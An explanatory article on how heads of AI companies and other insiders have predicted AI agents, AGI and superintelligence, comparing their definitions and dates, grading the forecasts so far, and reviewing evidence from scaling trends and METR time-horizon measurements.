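# Industry predictions of AI agents, AGI and superintelligence within a few years, and how they have fared

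## What exactly is being predicted, and when can a prediction be graded?

Industry predictions about advanced AI are public statements, mostly by the heads of AI companies, about what AI will be able to do and by when. The best known come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their companies build large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, and increasingly from images, sound and computer use, and produce text or actions in response to instructions. All three men expect these systems, or close successors, to rival people at most intellectual work within years rather than decades. That level of ability is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

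People mean different things by AGI, and the meaning affects what they do about it. During war games in 2024, participants gave dramatically different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of that report's text, and its human authors checked it.)

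### Four kinds of claim

"AI will replace programmers by 2027" could be any of four claims. The most modest is that AI can do a task, such as writing a function, summarising a contract or reading a scan. A much stronger claim is that AI can do a whole job, which includes work nobody wrote down, like noticing that the client has sent the wrong file. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reported that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI, though they were still working as engineers.

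AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, though the exact threshold depends on the speaker. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and speakers seldom give a threshold for it. In the blog post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) described superintelligence by what it would bring: much faster scientific discovery and greater abundance. That description is too imprecise to determine the day superintelligence arrived.

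Any of these claims can also be about what AI can do or about what it does in the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity or employment measurably shifts. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may be a poor guide for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

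Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code, whereas a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not class ChatGPT on its own as an agent, but would class a system as one if it took a research question, searched for papers, filtered them and summarised the findings. A single product line can now include both, since OpenAI also sells a ChatGPT Agent.

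For a working definition, the best place to look is a catalogue that had to decide what to let in. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set four conditions, and a system had to meet all of them:

- It does most of its work without continuous input from the user, though it may still turn to the user for critical decisions.
- It breaks a high-level goal into steps, with at least three tool calls made on its own.
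- It changes something outside the conversation, which in practice means it can write to a computer and choose its own tools.
- It copes with vague instructions and new tasks, so a program with one narrow function does not qualify.

They also screened for public availability and for commercial or public importance, and selected 30 of 95 candidate products. The criteria for agency are easy to meet. An assistant can make three tool calls in a few seconds, and none of the criteria requires it to be good at a profession such as accountancy. A buyer who knows that a product is an agent therefore knows very little about whether it can do professional work.

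Marketing departments use the term even more loosely. In a report carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to companies calling any computer action "agentic", even looking something up on the web. It is more useful to ask how much the human still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model with the same tools can operate at any of these levels, because the developer chooses how often it must stop and ask the user.

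### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans".

Arena Magazine noted that Amodei avoids the term AGI because of its "sci-fi baggage and hype", but that his own definition will sound very much like science fiction to most people. He uses the term "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a person working remotely, and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much higher bar than OpenAI's definition of AGI. It is already close to superintelligence, since the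 model would do remote work with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". A predicted date for powerful AI is therefore not interchangeable with one for AGI as OpenAI defines it.

In a public conversation at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can" (IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He said that systems at the time lacked true creativity, continual learning and long-term planning. He also objected that they were uneven, since a model might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then get an easy problem wrong because of its phrasing. He has also argued that AGI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own as well as solve other people's problems, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

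He proposes the Einstein test, which would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he was still proposing it in October 2026. The test is unusually concrete but awkward to run, because someone would have to train a new model, keep every later hint out of its data, and decide how close it must get to Einstein's equations to pass. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.

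| | OpenAI's charter | Anthropic's powerful AI | Hassabis's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | Most economically valuable work | Most intellectual fields, plus anything a remote worker can do | Everything human cognition can do |
| Standard of comparison | "Humans", not further specified | Nobel Prize winners | The full range of the human brain |
| Weak spots | Allowed, if most work is covered | Allowed in a minority of fields | Not allowed |
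| Proposed test | None | None | Einstein test |

A hypothetical AI system keeps accounts, drafts contracts, maintains software, answers customers and handles most other office work, all better and at lower cost than the people who do this work today. It runs for days unsupervised. But it has never produced an original idea in biology, and its experience doesn't change what it can do unless an engineer retrains it.

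Whether this system is AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on whether "economically valuable work" includes nursing and bricklaying, which the charter leaves open. The system falls short of the Nobel standard for powerful AI, and it fails Hassabis's definition on creativity and learning. If it had Nobel-level ability in most fields and ran as millions of copies at high speed, it would be powerful AI, but it would still fail Hassabis's definition as long as it could not learn from experience. A system that derived general relativity but could not plan a week's work would pass the Einstein test and still fail his definition.

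Real systems also get different verdicts under different definitions of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of six families of definition, only the one that measures task performance supported the claim. Three did not, the economic family was inconclusive without data on AI replacing workers, and the last does not treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight. The disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things.

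### What a forecaster has to state

To grade a prediction, a reader needs a threshold, a deadline, a scope and a probability. Most statements by industry leaders lack at least one of these.

The threshold should be something that a believer and a sceptic could both check. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" does not quite meet that standard, so in late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translated it into work that powerful AI should be able to automate: AI research itself, the remote part of scientific research at almost any given company, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. According to the post, Anthropic's prediction would be clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027. Scope is whether the predicted change has to happen inside one laboratory, in a few companies or across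 an economy.

Speakers leave out the probability more often than any other part of a prediction. When Anthropic announced its advice to the White House in March 2025, it said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" suggests better than even odds, while "could" is compatible with one chance in ten.

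The probability attached to a prediction matters because a single miss is weak evidence. Redwood Research took Anthropic to mean about 50% and put its own estimate at around 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, that outcome had a probability of 0.5 on Anthropic's view and 0.94 on Redwood's, a ratio of about 1.9. A reader who began undecided between the two should then favour Redwood by roughly 65 to 35. If powerful AI did arrive on time, the ratio would be about 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

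A run of misses is stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single miss. If someone makes five independent forecasts at 50% and the 50% is right, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 32. With ten forecasts, it is 1 in 1,024. But someone who overestimates the general pace of AI will predict progress in coding, agents and AGI too early, so ten such misses are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The count also has to include the hits, which people remember less well.

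A forecaster who names a date may mean her most likely year, her median or the early edge of her range. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades and "never". Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027. Her median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. She could write a story about AGI arriving in 2027 while thinking there is a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this long tail of late dates, which pulls the median past the mode. The phrase "as soon as 2027" marks the early edge of the range.

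Some dates also assume that nothing slows AI progress. Amodei predicted a few years at most if the exponential trend in AI capability continues, "which is not certain". Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress continue, and list what could interrupt them, including tight credit, a shortage of computing power, public backlash and regulation. A forecaster's date will normally be earlier if it assumes no slowdown than if it accounts for those risks. It seems fair to void a forecast if a condition stated in advance fails, but not to excuse a missed forecast with a condition added after the deadline.

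### A worked example: agents "join the workforce"

In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quoted the sentence correctly but also dropped the hedge, telling readers that agents "will" join the workforce.

The prediction has a clear deadline of 31 December 2025. It is about deployment, so no benchmark score can settle it. Everything else in it needs interpretation, and generous and demanding readers would look for different evidence.

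| | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| "AI agents" | Products that meet the four conditions of Staufer and colleagues | The same, with the human only approving or observing |
| "Join the workforce" | Some companies give agents regular tasks that staff used to do | Agents carry the whole of a job for months |
| "Companies" | A handful, AI companies included | Many, in several industries outside AI |
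| "Materially change the output" | A company credibly reports more work done, such as more customer cases closed | Accounts or a comparison with similar teams show the change, without relying on the seller's word |
| "May" | A real possibility | More likely than not |

For either version of the forecast to count as correct, every row except the last must be satisfied. The last row concerns Altman's confidence. If "may" is read loosely, the forecast can't be wrong, even if no agent does any work in 2025. It therefore makes sense to grade whether the event happened, and to count the hedge against any later claim that he predicted it.

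A chatbot whose answers an employee pastes into a document does not count under either version, nor does a trial that the company abandoned after a month. If agents met the strict version in mid-2026, a fair scorecard would record that the forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the year.

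## When have industry leaders said AGI and superintelligence will arrive?

By December 2026, the dates that the heads of the large AI companies gave for AGI, or something beyond it, ranged only from late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) to late 2029 (Hassabis). Hassabis has brought his date forward, Elon Musk has repeatedly pushed his back, and Altman has made more dramatic statements but dropped the dates. Other well-known people in the industry, including two OpenAI co-founders, expect it to take longer.

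### Sam Altman

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", and that it might take longer. Counting from the essay's publication, that means March 2030 if "a few" is two, December 2032 if it is three, and mid-2038 if it is five.

He was more definite in January 2025. In *Reflections* he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and in a Bloomberg interview the same month he said AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term". That term ends on 20 January 2029, and "probably" implies better than even odds. jessicata, who publishes a yearly collection of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong, lists the prediction under 2029. It is unclear what would count as AGI, because OpenAI's traditional understanding of the term goes back to its charter,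 whose phrase about economically valuable work has no settled meaning.

Altman does sometimes lower expectations, at least for the coming weeks. Later that January, after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he posted that it had not, that it would not deploy AGI the next month, and that his followers should cut their expectations "100x". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, also quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

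In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that the least likely part of the work was done. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and thought useful robots might follow in 2027, but he gave no year for superintelligence.

The date people now associate with him, 2030, comes from an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt* that September. He said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things people cannot do. That makes 2030 the latest date he expected for such models, and he described their ability so loosely that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, arguably had it in 2020. He spoke separately, and with a nearer date, about superintelligence. In "another couple of years", he said, AI might plausibly make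 scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that would start to feel like superintelligence.

Altman's 2030 prediction came before his February 2026 remarks about 2028, so it doesn't show that he pushed his forecast back. The 2030 date has caused some confusion because Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, which Fortune published in June 2026, is a version of an article the magazine first ran in September 2025.

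Altman made the February statement at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). "Early versions" is a lower bar than superintelligence itself. *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) reports that he also said more intellectual capacity might reside inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, and conceded that he could be wrong. The end of 2028 will not settle that claim, because there is no agreed unit for intellectual capacity.

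After February, Altman stopped predicting specific years. In July he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026), which also reported his recollection that superintelligence had felt like a distant dream a decade earlier. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow or control. In early December he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported his newest statement, from a podcast released on 6 December, that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", which conflicts with his July remark that we were already in it.

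In September 2026, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence, and that now "it may happen". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statements. In 2025 he told *Die Welt* that something he would call superintelligence was plausible in a couple of years, and he had already published an essay calling it close. He may now mean something stronger by the word, in which case his 2025 and 2026 dates concern different things. He may also have been less sure in 2025 than he sounded, which would mean that his public confidence is a poor guide to what he privately believes.

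### Elon Musk

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and later started xAI, which built the chatbot Grok. He has given more dates than any of the others.

| Date of statement | What AI would surpass | Predicted date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | Not stated |
| July 2020 | Humans, by a wide margin | Before mid-2025 | "I think" |
| 2023 | Superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 | Not stated |
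| April 2024 | Any single human | End of 2025, or April 2026 | "My guess", "probably" |
| April 2024 | All humans together | 2029 | "Probably" |
| June 2025 | Any human at anything | 2025, or else 2026 | "May"; "for sure" |
| January 2026 | Any single human | End of 2026, or else 2027 | "Might"; "no later than" |
| January 2026 | All humans together | 2030 or 2031 | "Probably" |
| July 2026 | All humans together | About 2031 | Not stated |
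| August 2026 | Humans at anything digital | End of 2027 | "Will" |
| September 2026 | Humans in all fields | End of 2027, or else 2028 | "Will"; "at the latest" |

In 2017, Elon Musk responded to a study that predicted AI would surpass humans at everything in 2060, saying he expected this two or three decades sooner (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). That forecast is still open and may turn out to be his most accurate. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047, which is closer to his forecast than 2060 was.

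He later predicted much shorter timelines. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years. In 2023 he said superintelligence was five or six years away, according to Entrepreneur (2024).

Musk's best-known forecast comes from an interview on 8 April 2024 with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's state investment fund. Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, pointed out that this was a big change from his earlier date of 2029 for full AGI. In another answer in the same interview, Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and said it was "probably next year, within two years", as quoted by BusinessLIVE (2024), which would mean April 2026 at the latest.

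Musk missed both deadlines, judging by his own later statements. At Davos in January 2026, three weeks after the first deadline, he said AI smarter than any human might arrive "by the end of this year", according to the World Economic Forum transcript, so he evidently did not think it had arrived in 2025. In late August, after the April deadline had also passed, he still placed superhuman digital work in 2027. jessicata graded the 2025 prediction "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it awkward to judge, but grading it as true would contradict Musk's own account.

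Musk said in 2024 that shortages of chips and electricity could limit progress, but he never made his date conditional on avoiding them. By January 2026 he was describing chip production as growing exponentially and electricity as the coming constraint, so it is hard to see what unmet condition would void the forecast. His 2020 prediction fails for a similar reason. In June 2025, when its five years were nearly up, he was saying that digital superintelligence was "quite close".

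Musk made his strongest statement in June 2025, when he said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". It did not come in 2025. The second deadline is 31 December 2026, but Musk has in effect already given it up, since in posts from August and September he put comparable achievements at the end of 2027 or in 2028.

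According to the August post, AI will do anything digital, meaning anything that doesn't involve moving physical matter, at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) took this to include coding, research, writing, legal work and design. In September Musk told the AI researcher François Chollet that his timeline was conservative. Chollet had predicted in 2021 that most sciences would become branches of computer science over ten to twenty years. Musk said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

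Musk's September range is a year later than the one he gave at Davos in January, when he said 2026 or, at the latest, 2027. Mehta's report nonetheless described it as another case of Musk bringing his timeline forward, as he had generally done from 2017 to 2024. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, correctly said that the date had moved later. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared the April 2024 and August 2026 forecasts and objected that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus says he offered a million-dollar bet against each forecast and got no answer.

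Marcus also says AI has solved approximately none of ten hard challenges he set at the end of 2024. That tally deserves less weight, because one reader of jessicata's list thought as early as January 2026 that a model could probably pass one of the challenges, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The verdict on Musk's 2025 date doesn't depend on the tally.

Missing a date has not made Musk more cautious about the next one. He went from "my guess" in 2024 to "for sure" in 2025 and "at the latest" in 2026. He also gave a reason to discount his dates when he closed his Davos interview by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right".

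### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has often described it as a twenty-year project, which implies AGI around 2030. His statements since have given dates both before and after that year.

In late 2024 he gave an estimate of roughly ten years. In January 2025 he said that AI able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity, was probably three to five years away. Two months later he told CNBC that AGI-like capabilities would emerge over five to ten years. The differences probably reflect rounding and the wording of the questions rather than new information, so any two of these answers are weak evidence of a trend.

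At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, one of the few times the head of a leading laboratory has given a probability. In April he called AGI within five years very likely, and in June he gave three to five years, plus or minus one year, according to the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029, and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about exactly how his forecasts changed, since some cite longer windows from Davos and from the India summit in February.

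His forecast moved quite a lot between January and April, from an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade to very likely within five years. Five years from April 2026 is April 2031, only a few months after the decade ends, and those extra months cannot explain the change. It is less clear how much he moved after that. Someone can think AGI is very likely within five years and also have a best guess of two to three years, because the first describes the far end of their range and the second its middle. October's window also lies inside the margin he gave in June. Still, he says he is updating, and there is no reason to doubt him on that.

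Hassabis has kept his demanding definition of AGI, so a prediction of 2028 or 2029 is in one respect bolder coming from him than from someone who defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work.

### Shane Legg and Jensen Huang

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, has kept the same forecast since at least 2011, while AI has gone from recognising cats in photographs to writing software. On his blog that year, he repeated a forecast for human-level AI centred on 2028, with 2025 as the most likely year. In 2025 he said that his forecast "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years".

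Legg sets a lower threshold for AGI than Hassabis does. What he calls minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. The year he thought most likely has passed without AGI by that definition, or at least without general agreement that it had arrived. This counts for little against him, because that year was never his median. If 2028 also passes without AGI, that won't refute his forecast either, since he gave it only even odds of arriving by then.

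Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading models, said in November 2023 that AGI would arrive within five years. At Stanford in March 2024, he said five years should be enough if AGI meant doing well on every test given to a computer, including bar and medical exams. He said it might take much longer by other definitions, because scientists disagree about how to describe the human mind. These statements put the deadline between November 2028 and March 2029, but in 2026 Huang said AGI had already arrived.

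People lower down in the industry have made bolder predictions. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that models were "near guaranteed" to be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. By AGI he meant only an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, as competently as Taelin himself. jessicata marked this prediction false without qualification, which was possible because Taelin had defined AGI precisely.

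### Insiders who expect a longer wait

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years off. He said the industry was entering a "decade of agents" rather than a year of agents. The agents of the time did not remember what people taught them, used computers clumsily and lacked many other abilities that an employer expects of an intern.

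He draws on his years at Tesla to argue that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the easy part, and that each further nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. This matters for agents because small error rates add up over many steps. If a job has twenty steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 12% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% about 98%. The weak point is the assumption that any mistake ruins the job, since an agent that notices and repairs its own errors can do far better.

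Karpathy has since changed his mind about part of this. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code by hand to having agents write most of it, a change he had not expected in October. Coding is the field in which a program can most easily check its own work, so capable agents in other fields could still be a long way off.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was five to twenty years away, which means between late 2030 and late 2045. He argues that models generalise much worse than people do. They score very well on tests, but when asked to fix a bug they can introduce a second one, and when asked to fix the second they bring back the first. He thinks more computing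 power applied to the same methods will not solve this, so the field needs new ideas, which do not arrive on a schedule. The early end of his range is about a year after the end of Hassabis's.

In October 2024 Yann LeCun gave a timeline close to Altman's, although the two are usually seen as opposites. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, said human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and noted that this agreed with Altman's estimate of a few thousand days. He added that the distribution had a long tail and that such things almost always take longer. He had previously spoken of longer periods, so his estimate had also shortened.

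LeCun differs mainly on the method. He holds that language models cannot lead to AGI, because text alone does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that the field needs models that learn to predict the world and plan within it. He has been wrong about specifics. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but GPT-4 answered the question correctly within about a year. His case is strongest when it concerns acting in the world, where a correct description is not much use.

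Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, predicted the longest wait. In 2024 he said that AGI in the standard sense, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, was "many decades away, maybe even longer". His examples of such tasks were learning to fly a plane and writing a doctoral thesis. He thought companies that promised AGI sooner had lowered the bar. In January 2026 he proposed a test for such claims, in which a judge spends several days giving work to a candidate with an ordinary internet-connected computer. The candidate passes by working as well as a skilled professional. This test is much easier to run than the Einstein test. It also omits flying planes, so an AI could pass it well before meeting the definition he used in 2024.

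Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate work. In 2025 he noted that extrapolating AI revenue growth would predict the full automation of remote work within ten years, but he gave this outcome only about a 30% chance. Commercial interest would push him towards a higher number. LeCun and Sutskever have the opposite incentive, because their companies' appeal to investors depends on today's methods falling short, whereas the appeal of OpenAI and xAI depends on those methods working.

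### Is AGI always the same distance away?

Sceptics often say that AGI is always five years away, or twenty. This can be tested by taking two predictions that the same person made about roughly the same threshold, and dividing the change in the predicted date by the time between the predictions. The result is 1 if the predicted date moved later by exactly the time that passed, 0 if it stayed the same, and negative if it moved earlier.

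The table uses the middle of each range. For Altman's "few thousand days", it uses 2,500 days, the middle of the 2,000 to 3,000 days discussed above.

| Forecast | Earlier prediction | Later prediction | Time between statements | Shift in date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, any human, first date named | April 2024: end of 2025 | September 2026: end of 2027 | 29 months | 24 months later | 0.8 |
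| Musk, any human, last date allowed | April 2024: April 2026 | September 2026: end of 2028 | 29 months | 33 months later | 1.1 |
| Musk, all humans together | April 2024: April 2029 | July 2026: July 2031 | 27 months | 27 months later | 1.0 |
| Hassabis, AGI, from January 2025 | January 2029 | October 2026: April 2029 | 21 months | 3 months later | 0.1 |
| Hassabis, AGI, from March 2025 | September 2032 | October 2026: April 2029 | 19 months | 41 months earlier | −2.2 |
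| Altman, superintelligence | September 2024: July 2031 | February 2026: February 2028 | 17 months | 41 months earlier | −2.4 |

The charge fits Musk's predictions since 2024 almost perfectly. He said AI that exceeds all of humanity was five years away in both April 2024 and January 2026, and about five years away in July 2026. *Elon Musk* (2026), in the Hungarian daily Népszava, reported the July prediction from his interview with The Economist. The charge doesn't fit him over a longer period, because his dates today are still well ahead of the 2030 to 2040 he gave in 2017. Some of the slippage since 2024 may also come from a more demanding prediction, as superhuman performance at everything digital is arguably a stronger claim than being smarter than any one person. But his wording in January 2026 was nearly identical to that of 2024, and the date had already slipped by a year.

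It doesn't fit Hassabis, whose predicted date either stayed the same or moved three and a half years closer, depending on which of two early 2025 interviews is the starting point. It fits Legg least of all, because his predicted date was 17 years away in 2011 and three years away in 2025.

Altman's predicted date for superintelligence came much closer after 2024, partly because he switched from predicting superintelligence to predicting "early versions" of it. Between September 2025 and February 2026 the date moved later, because he put superintelligence a couple of years away both times. Five months is too short a period for this to count against him, and he has not given a year since. He has not publicly replaced his January 2029 deadline for AGI with a later one.

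A forecaster can keep pushing back the predicted date of AGI without acting in bad faith or even forecasting badly. Suppose someone believes that each year has a 13% chance of bringing AGI, regardless of what happened the year before. Her median is five years away, and it will still be five years away each year until AGI arrives, unless something else changes her mind. She could honestly say "five years" for a decade, though ten years without AGI should make her question the 13% estimate.

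This might excuse Musk's repeated forecast of five years until AI exceeds all of humanity, which he mostly hedged with "probably". But someone who expects a steady 13% chance each year cannot give a latest date, so it does not excuse the claims "next year for sure", "no later than next year" or "at the latest".

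## What evidence is offered for dates so close?

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The company had just shown o3, a model that solved science and maths problems its predecessors could not, and the two events were probably connected. The case for AGI within a few years starts from how fast models have improved. Supporters say that developers have several ways to improve models, that the gains have followed regular trends, and that AI will soon speed up the research behind those gains.

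### Four ways to improve a model

The oldest way to improve AI models is to train them with more compute, meaning more calculation. As of early 2025, developers had been increasing training compute more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the calculation needed for a given result about tenfold every two years. Together these trends amount to roughly a twelvefold yearly increase in effective compute. Each tenfold increase in compute had brought a fairly steady gain across many benchmarks, so people who followed these "scaling laws" expected something like GPT-4 before it appeared.

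In 2024 developers began to use reinforcement learning successfully to train models to reason. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, lets it write out its reasoning, and trains it to favour the reasoning that led to right answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions, most of which people with a PhD in the relevant field can answer. GPT-4 did little better than chance on it in 2023, but OpenAI's o1, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 70% the following year, about level with the PhDs. Developers can also use the correct solutions as training data for the next model.

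Models also do better if they reason for longer before answering. OpenAI let o1 reason for up to 100 times longer than normal on coding problems, and its accuracy kept rising. Finally, better agent software gives the model tools and shows it the results of its actions, so a model that can write a function can also run it, read the error message and try again.

These improvements compound, for the reason Karpathy gives when he warns about reliability. If any mistake ruins a job, an agent that gets 90% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of about seven steps. At 99% the job can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% nearly 700. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible job about ten times longer, so steady gains in accuracy can produce rapid growth in the length of task an agent can do.

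In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that all four methods would keep working through 2028. In October he concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that they had kept working so far. He had expected too little progress, because he had not known whether the faster pace since 2024 would last and had often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one.

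### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are poor at showing a long trend because models soon reach the top of the scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks models can do, based on how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, took three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours.

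Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, first attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

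p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, for instance, an agent would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people whose times are used to measure difficulty are also new to the task. On some repairs to METR's own software that Kwa and colleagues tested, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer tasks, which nobody has shown, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the code about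 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best public model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. In a later version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues reported 110 minutes for o3, up from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from one hour, it would have been about seven hours by then.

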